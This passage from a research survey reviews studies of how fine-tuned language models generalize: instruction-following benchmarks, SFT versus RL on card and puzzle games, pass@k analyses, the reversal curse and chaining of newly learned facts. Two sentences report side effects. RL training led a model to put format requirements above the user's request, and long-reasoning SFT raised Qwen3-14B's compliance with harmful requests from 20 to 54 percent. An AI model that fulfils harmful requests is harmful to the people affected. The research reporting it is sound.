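Another test adds unfamiliar requirements to ordinary requests. A popular benchmark, IFEval, checks 25 kinds of requirement, such as a maximum number of sentences. By 2025, models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80 percent on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds, including a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent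 on IFBench. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 82.4 percent on IFEval and 28.9 percent on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models had overfitted to the familiar 25 requirements. That is probably part of the reason for the drop, but they also chose the new requirements to be difficult, so the drop reflects difficulty as well as novelty. Their training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning on IFEval's requirements and 29 others, with a program checking each answer. Tülu 3's score on the 58 unseen requirements rose to 45.9 percent without any added parameters. Training on more varied requirements helped, as did combining several in one prompt. Models trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than models trained on a wider range.

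The training led the model to prioritize the requirement over the request, and it lowered one version's score for general helpfulness from 33.5 to 21.3.

By May 2026, a Grok model from xAI had the best score on IFBench, 82.9 percent, according to Ai2 (2026), the institute that built the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9 percent and the leading Claude models between 54 and 59, although Claude Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on a broad index of ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, the company that ran these tests, told Ai2 that the skill IFBench tests rarely improves as a by-product of progress in areas like coding. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so some developers may have trained on similar requirements. Either way, the gap of about 17 points or more between two models of similar general ability suggests that performance depends heavily on the choice of training, not only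 on capacity.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also found evidence in favour of broad training data. Small, carefully selected datasets improved general answers but not scores on IFEval, where training on the full data did better. The thousand examples that were enough for LIMA's conversational style may therefore be too few for exact instructions. *CLASS-IT* (Capone, Bondielli and Lenci, 2025) tested instruction tuning on very small models, with 100 and 140 million parameters. The tuned models learned slightly better in later fine-tuning, but showed no consistent gain on tests without that fine-tuning. But they were pretrained on only about 91 million words, so they may have lacked the abilities that the instructions required.

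Agents, models that act through software tools, have shown losses like those of FLAN's small models. Preliminary experiments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that as reinforcement learning raised agents' scores in their training environments, their scores in unseen environments fell. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that such agents are now limited by the supply of varied experience, particularly environments with different rules, rather than by model capacity.

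## Whether reasoning methods carry over to new rules and subjects

If the bank shortens its notice period from 30 days to 14 and puts the new period in the model's instructions, the model may still write 30. A 2025 paper tested this kind of change with playing cards, and its title became a slogan for the view that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fails in such cases and reinforcement learning (RL) succeeds.

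### A card game with a changed rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a game called GeneralPoints. The model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always includes the current rule.

With a king, two fours and a six, the training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 24. The test rule counts it as 13, so the same sum comes to 27, and reaching 24 takes something like 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. A model can find this if it has learned to read the rule and do the arithmetic, but not if it has learned that a king is always 10.

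In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets and picks an action at each step. The actions are compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of compute for each. In RL, a program checked each answer, reported what was wrong and let the model try again. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved, or of single navigation steps chosen correctly, under the unseen rule.

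| Task | After the first round | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Every score fell with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and rose with reinforcement learning (RL). The same happened when only the appearance changed. After training on black cards, the model's score on red cards went from 23.6 percent to 13.7 percent with SFT and to 41.2 percent with RL.

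Some of these results are weaker than the slogan suggests. With the new card rule, RL added only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed on about 85 percent of hands. The gain also depended on how many tries the model got. In the text version, the gain was about 0.5 points with one try and 6 points with ten.

RL also needed SFT first. Without it, the base model's output rambled, and the scoring program couldn't find an answer in it. A model that had already had too much SFT kept applying the training rule even after RL. SFT's collapse in navigation is the more striking result, and most of the replies try to explain it.

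### Why the models ignored the new rule

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts replaced them with numbers, letters or random symbols and defined each one. After SFT on answers alone, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 98 percent of puzzles with the old commands and none with the new ones.

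Lin and colleagues tested whether the model was unable to play with new commands or was ignoring them. They built a fake version of the game in which the prompt introduced the numbered commands, but the scoring program accepted only the old words. The model solved 93 percent of these puzzles, which showed that it could still play well but was not using the part of the prompt that had changed.

One would expect this from the training data, where the puzzle changed in every example but the list of commands stayed the same. Reading the list never lowered the loss, so training would not have taught the model to use it.

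Lin and colleagues then varied the list, still training with SFT. Each training example used four random words as commands, with their meanings in the prompt. The model now solved 84 to 92 percent of puzzles with unseen commands and none in the fake version. Its score with the original commands fell only to 91 percent.

Varying the rule wasn't enough for the card game. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in percent.

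| Training | Face cards count as 10 | All count as 5 | Count as 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed rule | 61 | 23 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| SFT on reasoning, fixed rule | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 89 | 84 | 29 |
| RL after a little SFT | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 | 22 |

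After training on varied rules, the model did much better when face cards counted as 5, but hardly better under the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule gives the face cards new values and also introduces numbers above 10, which the training hands never contained. Some of the failure in the original experiment may therefore have come from errors in arithmetic rather than from misreading the rule.

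Training on written-out reasoning made the biggest difference in the card game. Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL, then had it write solutions and kept the correct ones as SFT data. A model that learned from these solutions solved 86 percent of hands under the 11-12-13 rule, even though face cards always counted as 10 in training. A written solution turns each card into a number before doing any arithmetic, so the model can apply the new rule at that step. In Sokoban, reasoning alone was less reliable. The Qwen model solved only 22 percent of puzzles with random symbols as commands, but all of them when its training also varied the commands.

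These results are good evidence that the original failure came from the data rather than from SFT itself, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because an RL-trained model wrote the reasoning. The RL comparison was also poor in places. A Llama model solved only 43 percent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, so it had not learned the game well. For every method, the researchers reported the version of the model with the best average over the tests, including those with new rules. A developer facing an unknown rule could not choose a version this way.

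### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually gets more training text out of the same problems because the model learns from several attempts at each one, whereas SFT often provides a single solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other sets of tasks, including science, planning and tasks in several languages.

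RL raised the average score on these other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem, written by the larger and stronger Qwen3-14B, improved mathematics scores about as much as RL but did worse than RL on the other tasks. SFT worked better with solutions written by the RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because they were closer to what the model being trained would have written itself. A mixture with 70 percent of solutions from the RL-trained copy and 30 percent from Qwen3-14B worked better still.

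The amount of data also mattered. Using one solution per problem gave SFT about 15,000 examples. When Hou and colleagues instead used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT nearly matched RL on the other tasks. They then added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to equal RL's total number of attempts, and SFT did as well as RL or better. With this much data and a 90-to-10 mixture, SFT did better than RL.

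Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions help because many contain correct steps. They also had a language model label the methods used in the solutions and found 138, a few common and most rare. With more solutions per problem, the training data included more of the rare methods. The fine-tuned models then used these methods more often on questions outside mathematics and got more questions right with them.

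To explain this, Hou and colleagues analysed a very simple network. Each question has K valid methods, and the SFT data mostly use one of them. In the test, only one method works. SFT does well on the test if the method that works there makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers, but gets at most half right if the share is 1/K or less. For K = 100, these shares are about 22 percent and 1 percent, although the proof is about large K. RL rewards any method that works, and in this model it ends up using all K equally, so it can handle every test question. In practice, RL uses the methods much less evenly, as the experiments on repeated attempts below show.

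Part of the gap between the methods probably comes from answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2 percent, the RL model 45.7 percent and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1 percent. Guessing would give about 10 percent, so a score of 1.1 suggests that the last model rarely gave its answer in a form the scoring program could read.

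Using SFT in place of RL also saves less in practice than it seems to. The best SFT mixtures consist mostly of text from an RL-trained model, so someone has to run RL before SFT can match it.

### Changing the SFT objective

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, changed the loss instead of the data. If the model gives the next token of a reference answer a probability p, SFT has a loss of −log p on that token. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss:

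∇(−log p) = −(1/p) · ∇p

Here ∇p is the direction in which p rises fastest. The factor 1/p is 2 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 50 percent, and 100 for a token to which it gave 1 percent. Wu and colleagues show that SFT is mathematically equivalent to a kind of RL that rewards only an exact copy of the reference answer and multiplies that reward by 1/p. They argue that this weighting makes training concentrate on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and therefore on the peculiarities of individual examples.

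Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by its probability:

L = − Σₜ sg(pₜ) · log pₜ

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and sg stands for "stop gradient", meaning that training treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The factor p then cancels the 1/p in the gradient of log p, so the gradient for each token is −∇p. In effect, training raises the probability of the right token instead of its logarithm.

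SFT raises the correct token's raw score, the value the network later converts into a probability, with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That strength is 0.99 for a token at 1 percent and 0.5 for one at 50 percent. With DFT, the strength is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 and 0.25 for the same tokens. A model trained with DFT therefore learns very little from tokens to which it gave a low probability and mostly strengthens choices that were already plausible under its own predictions.

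Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3 percent on five mathematics tests before training, 23.6 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 37.2 after dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). On olympiad problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 15.9 to 12.6 percent with SFT but rose to 27.1 with DFT. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 1.0 percent to 6.3 with SFT and 11.0 with DFT. The Qwen models, which had specialized in mathematics, gained much more from DFT than Llama did, as one would expect from a method that builds on what the model already finds likely.

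These tests show that DFT helps on harder problems in the training subject, but they don't show that mathematics training carries over to other subjects. The solutions came from NuminaMath, a collection of uneven quality, so part of DFT's benefit may come from limiting the harm done by bad examples. A different study found that ordinary SFT on solutions from this collection did a great deal of damage.

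### Longer training can reverse the result

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the replies. It keeps the SFT objective fixed and varies the length of training, the data and the model. The main dataset has 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long chain of thought generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers.

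They first trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch (one pass through the data). As in earlier work, SFT on mathematics improved the model's mathematics but did little for other subjects, or harmed them. They then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. The table gives average scores over three runs, in percent. AIME24 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and IFEval is the instruction-following test from the previous section.

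| Training so far | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| A quarter of an epoch | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| One epoch | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| Four epochs | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| Eight epochs | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

After one epoch of training only on math problems, the model was slightly better at programming and science but worse at following instructions. After eight epochs, it was much better at programming and science than before training, and slightly better at following instructions.

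Answer length followed a similar course. On the science questions, it rose from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 at the low point, then fell to 9,000. Early in training, the model wrote long answers but kept pursuing ideas that led nowhere. Later, its answers were shorter and more often correct. Ren and colleagues think the model first learned to imitate long reasoning and only later learned to use it.

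Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps was the same. With 2,500 examples repeated eight times, the model reached 61.7 percent on AIME24. With about 20,000 examples seen once each, it reached 48.0 percent. Overfitting appeared most clearly when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs.

Long training doesn't make up for bad solutions. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the same problems with the human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are short and sometimes skip steps. After eight epochs, its programming score had fallen from 37.5 to 20.4 percent.

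### The same data on four sizes of model

Ren and colleagues also trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the 20,480 long solutions. The table shows each model's scores before and after eight epochs, from a single run.

| Parameters | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 |
| 4 billion | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 |
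| 8 billion | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 |
| 14 billion | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 |

The smallest model got slightly worse at three of the four, including the kind of mathematics it was training on. The largest improved substantially in every subject. The two sizes in between gained a lot in mathematics but little in programming. (The science gains of the 4-billion-parameter model look larger than they are. It started well below the 25 percent that guessing gives on four options, so part of the improvement must have come from finishing with a usable answer.)

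A lack of storage capacity can't easily explain why the smallest model failed. Even if all 20,480 solutions had the maximum length of 16,384 tokens, they would total about 336 million tokens. At 1 bit per token, storing them would take about a tenth of the capacity of 1.7 billion parameters that hold 2 bits each.

The small model seems to have lacked control over its reasoning. Its responses on AIME24 averaged about 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so it must often have reached the limit before giving an answer. In one case, it found the right candidates early and then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers. The researchers also compared how well the smallest and largest models predicted the training solutions. The largest had its clearest advantage on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where a solution changes direction. The gap was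 smaller on routine calculation.

### What a toy game taught

If long solutions teach a way of working as well as mathematics, some of the benefit should remain when the mathematics is removed. Ren and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game like GeneralPoints in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. They trained models on 20,000 rounds of the game with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, which included many failed attempts, backtracking and checks.

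After training on searching for answers in a simple game, Qwen3-14B improved from 14.7 to 41.7 percent on AIME24 and from 37.5 to 43.8 percent on LiveCodeBench. When it was trained instead on thousands of worked solutions to real mathematics problems, without the chains of thought, it scored only 17.0 percent on AIME24. This is some of the best evidence that a reasoning method can carry over to a new subject through supervised fine-tuning.

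InternLM2.5-20B gained almost nothing in mathematics from the same game. Its AIME24 score rose from 1.7 to 2.3 percent, or from five right answers out of 300 to seven. Although it has 6 billion more parameters than Qwen3-14B, it was much weaker at mathematics to begin with, scoring 53.7 percent on the easier MATH500 test against Qwen's 77.8. The game can teach a model to try another approach, but only one it has already learned. When InternLM2.5-20B trained on the real mathematics problems with long reasoning, its AIME24 score did improve, to 16.7 percent.

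Qwen3-14B may have succeeded without learning a new method. Lin and colleagues note that Qwen3 models were pretrained on a lot of reasoning-heavy text. The model may already have known how to search and backtrack, in which case fine-tuning on the game only made it do so more often. Comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning can't show which explanation is right.

The long reasoning also weakened refusals: the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B fulfilled rose from 20.0 to 53.7 percent.

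Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with RL on the same mathematics problems, for the same number of updates. The better of two RL versions reached 19.7 percent on AIME24, against 66.0 percent for SFT. This reverses the slogan, but the comparison isn't equal, because the SFT model learned from a stronger model's solutions while the RL model had only its own attempts to learn from.

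### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces. In GRPO, the form of RL in most of these experiments, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right attempts then get A = 1.73 and the wrong ones get A = −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This clearly helps a model that is right a quarter of the time, but it's less clear how it could help with a problem the model never gets right.

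To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try many times. They call a problem solved at pass@k if at least one of k attempts is right. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they usually run a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 4 of 256 attempts are right, pass@1 is 1.6 percent, pass@64 is 69 percent and pass@256 is 100 percent. Averaged over a test, pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k at large k is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

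In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL in this way. The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out mathematics problems.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems when each model had 256 attempts, and its lead grew as RL continued. The base model also overtook the RL model with more attempts in programming and in problems with images. With up to 1,024 attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems, while its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions.

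Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's solutions raised the share of problems solved within k attempts, at both small and large k. This fits the advantage SFT had in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

If this result holds, RL extends a model only to unseen cases that the pretrained model could already solve given enough attempts. The result has limited practical importance, because a model that is right the first time is much more useful to the bank than one that is right somewhere in 256 drafts. Nobody wants to read 256 answers to find the right one, and outside mathematics and programming there is often no program that can pick it out.

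### Replies to the pass@k experiments

A model that tries hundreds of times can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME24 problems by hand. The model got seven of these problems right, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one valid solution.

Their standard for a valid solution may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct, for a problem about 900 residents and their possessions, contains two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts the second total from the first, so the final answer is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

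A stricter measure counts a correct answer only if a judge model also accepts the reasoning. Using it, Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL's gains lasted at large k. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) traces much of this disagreement to the prompt. In its experiments, RL appeared to add 36 percentage points at 192 attempts, but only when the prompt made the model skip its usual thinking phase, which RL then restored. When the base model could think normally, RL did not widen the range of problems solved, but it raised single-attempt success by 7.2 points and cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 9.6 to 1.6 percent.

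Other experiments from 2026 also suggest that RL helps models solve problems more reliably rather than solve new ones. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), RL raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.3 to 19.8 percent, but with 256 attempts per problem the two models scored almost the same, at 61.6 and 61.4 percent. Replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices improved the base model's accuracy. Inserting "wait" more often by a fixed rule did not have the same benefit, so the RL model seems to have learned when to reconsider, as well as to reconsider more often.

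*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts at a problem and got all of them wrong. This standard is easy for RL to meet, because a model that is right 5 percent of the time still fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Even so, the paper concludes that RL rarely enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Similarly, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that RL makes stored facts easier to recall, and that the RL-trained model's lead over the earlier model shrinks as the number of attempts approaches 256.

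The best evidence that RL adds new abilities comes from looking at individual problems instead of totals. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After RL, the model solved some of them, but the total number of problems it could solve didn't rise because it lost the ability to solve an even larger number of others.

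Some of those gains could be chance. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training. A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and it then solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Training on problems the model already solved more often could reduce the number solved.

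The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found seems to depend on the training problems, and perhaps on the length of training. Their runs lasted a few hundred steps, and they left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer and on several subjects, reported gains that persisted at large k.

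## New facts that are memorized but not used

Suppose a bank moves the accounts of customers who have died to its Leeds office, which closes at 4 p.m. It fine-tunes its model on both facts, and the model can then answer questions about each one separately. A woman whose father has died asks how late she can call about his account. Anyone who knew both facts would say 4 p.m., but fine-tuned models often fail at questions that require combining two facts like this, even though they can store far more facts than the bank could teach them.

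### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind involves only one fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Every training sentence gave the name before the description for 30 people, and the description before the name for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts work both ways.

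When the description came before the name in training, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, correctly answered 96.7 percent of questions that gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1 percent of those that gave the name and asked for the description. When the name came first, it scored 50 percent in the trained order and zero in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The researchers also tried other model sizes, more data and many training settings, but none helped.

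Next-word prediction is the likely cause. A sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" trains the model to predict the description that follows the name. The loss can reach zero without the model learning to predict the name from the description.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and after ordinary training it still answered close to zero percent of reversed questions correctly. They then put a second copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to predict the name from the description. Its score on the invented celebrities rose to 45 percent. When they hid other words but never the name, the score fell back to zero.

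BERT-Large, a much older model that learns by filling in hidden words, reached 86.4 percent with less than a tenth as many parameters. The prediction task used in training matters more here than the model's size. Even in the successful models, the internal values for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the models stored them as two separate entries.

### Where the curse stands now

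Current models show a milder form of the problem with facts from pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. GPT-5 could recall 82.9 percent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

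Increasing model size helped more with storing facts than with using them. The share of missing facts fell from 85 percent in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23 percent in the one with 27 billion. The share that a model had stored but couldn't reliably recall without reasoning grew to as much as 40 percent.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They concluded that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. That is plausible for Wikipedia facts, which other web pages often state in the opposite order. It doesn't fit facts that a model has seen only in fine-tuning and in only one order, since the GPT-3 models gave the right name no more probability than a wrong one.

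Developers can largely avoid the reversal curse by changing the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that showing facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. It attributes the curse to word order, not to difficulty with the meaning of inverse relations. Diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words in any order, also have less trouble with reversals, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that they still fail on some.

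A more surprising remedy doesn't include the reversed facts in training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts about who is married to whom. The added sentences contain no information about marriages, but they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50 percent. The researchers prove that a one-layer network trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every possible wife of Bob the same score, and that the added sentences make Alice's score the highest. The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which it might learn in pretraining.

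### Two new facts in one question

A developer can write every fact in both orders, but it's much harder to anticipate every question that combines two facts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions with facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before fine-tuning, six Qwen and Llama models answered 3.8 to 6 percent of questions about these facts correctly, so nearly all the facts were new to them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,000 facts at a time, for 50 passes through the data.

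One of their examples has two training questions: "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?" (IGFBP3) and "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?" (Mecasermin). The test question is "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" The model has to get from the embryo to IGFBP3 and then to Mecasermin, because no training question mentions both the embryo and the drug.

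Other test questions have an answer that two facts share. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and that ALB carries the drug Propiolactone, along with an irrelevant fact about a side effect of Acitretin. It must then name the protein that carries both drugs. The table shows the percentage of biomedical questions each model got right after fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Single facts | Shared answer | Two facts chained |
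|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | 79.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 99.7 | 79.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 99.6 | 77.4 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 99.4 | 87.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 99.3 | 81.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 98.6 | 79.5 | 18.2 |

The high scores for shared answers are weak evidence that the models combined facts. A model that ignored Propiolactone and recalled only which protein carries Acitretin would also answer ALB. This shortcut fails on chained questions, because recalling only the first fact gives the wrong answer.

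Larger models did slightly better at chaining biomedical facts. With academic facts, accuracy rose only from 4.6 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 6.8 percent for the largest, and it fell from 8.2 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 7.2 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. Lack of storage can't be the reason, because the models recalled nearly every fact and, by Tan and colleagues' estimate for LoRA adapters, the adapter on the 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 40,000 bits for each of the 1,000 facts. Teaching fewer facts didn't solve the problem either, as chaining accuracy stayed between 8 and 18 percent with anything from 100 to 10,000 facts.

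Some of the failures may come from the questions. For instance, many genes are active in an embryo, but the scoring accepted only the answers listed in the data. But models did even worse in an experiment with cleaner questions. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also trained the models on 450 examples of how to combine such facts. When asked directly where another invented person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance. One of the four was GPT-4o, then among the leading models.

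The models of Balesni and colleagues did well when they could write out the intermediate step, which puts the spouse's name into the text where the model can read it. Reasoning also helped in the biomedical tests, and there the larger models gained far more. Dai and colleagues report that it raised chaining accuracy from 7.8 to 13.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model and from 12.4 to 39 percent for the largest. So size does seem to help a model use new facts step by step, though it does little for direct answers. (Reasoning lowered the scores for shared answers, at least partly because the scoring rejected any response without the label "Answer:".)

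More training sometimes helped too. In separate runs, Dai and colleagues taught a model only the two facts needed for one question and tested it after each pass. With LoRA, models memorized both facts after about 10 passes. In the runs where they also learned to answer the chained question, that took about five or six more passes. After 30 passes, they could answer about a third of the chained questions under a more lenient scoring rule. Full fine-tuning raised this to about 60 percent for the two Qwen models but made no difference for the two Llama models.

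### Facts in the wrong layers

Dai and colleagues looked inside the models to find out why they weren't combining the facts. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token, called a representation. To answer the question about the embryo in one pass through the layers, the model has to retrieve IGFBP3 early enough for later layers to look up the drug. If IGFBP3 only appears near the top of the stack, the layers that could have used it have already run.

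The researchers tested this by copying a representation from one layer to another:

1. They ran the chained question through the model and saved the representation of the word "embryo" at one layer.
2. They ran the same question again and, at a different layer, overwrote the representation of "embryo" with the saved one.
3. They let the model finish and checked its answer.

They repeated this for every combination of layers. The copied numbers came from the model's own attempt at the same question, so copying added no outside information. A right answer after copying therefore suggests that the model already had the information it needed, but in a layer where the rest of the calculation couldn't use it.

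Copying between the best pair of layers for each question raised accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 7.8–18.2 percent to 31.6–54.2 percent. The most useful copies went into the middle layers, usually from late layers but sometimes from early ones, and copying into the last layers never helped.

These figures are an upper limit, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has 36 layers, so each question had 1,296 chances. As a check, the researchers copied in representations from unrelated questions. This raised the model's accuracy from 11.4 to 18.4 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for representations from the same question. The comparison is uneven, because the check gave each question only 36 chances, one per layer. But the gap is large, and the useful copies clustered in the same layers, which luck would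 not explain.

The researchers also tracked this process during training. In 26 runs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually learned to answer the chained question. When it had just memorized the facts, the model could already answer correctly with copying in 73 percent of these runs, but without copying in only 12 percent. The usable information then spread to more layers until copying was no longer necessary. In failed runs, it stopped spreading before that point. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because the loss is almost zero once the model can recite the facts, so there is little left to drive further changes to the parameters.

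They turned this diagnosis into a training method, which adds a term to the loss:

L = −log p(answer) + λ · ‖h_mid − sg(h_late)‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_late is the representation of the fact's subject, such as "embryo", three quarters of the way through the model's layers, and h_mid is its representation halfway through. The added term is large when the two differ, so training moves the middle representation towards the late one. As in dynamic fine-tuning, sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, in this case the late representation, so that it doesn't move towards the middle one. The weight λ sets how much the term counts. The method needs only the single facts, not examples of chained questions.

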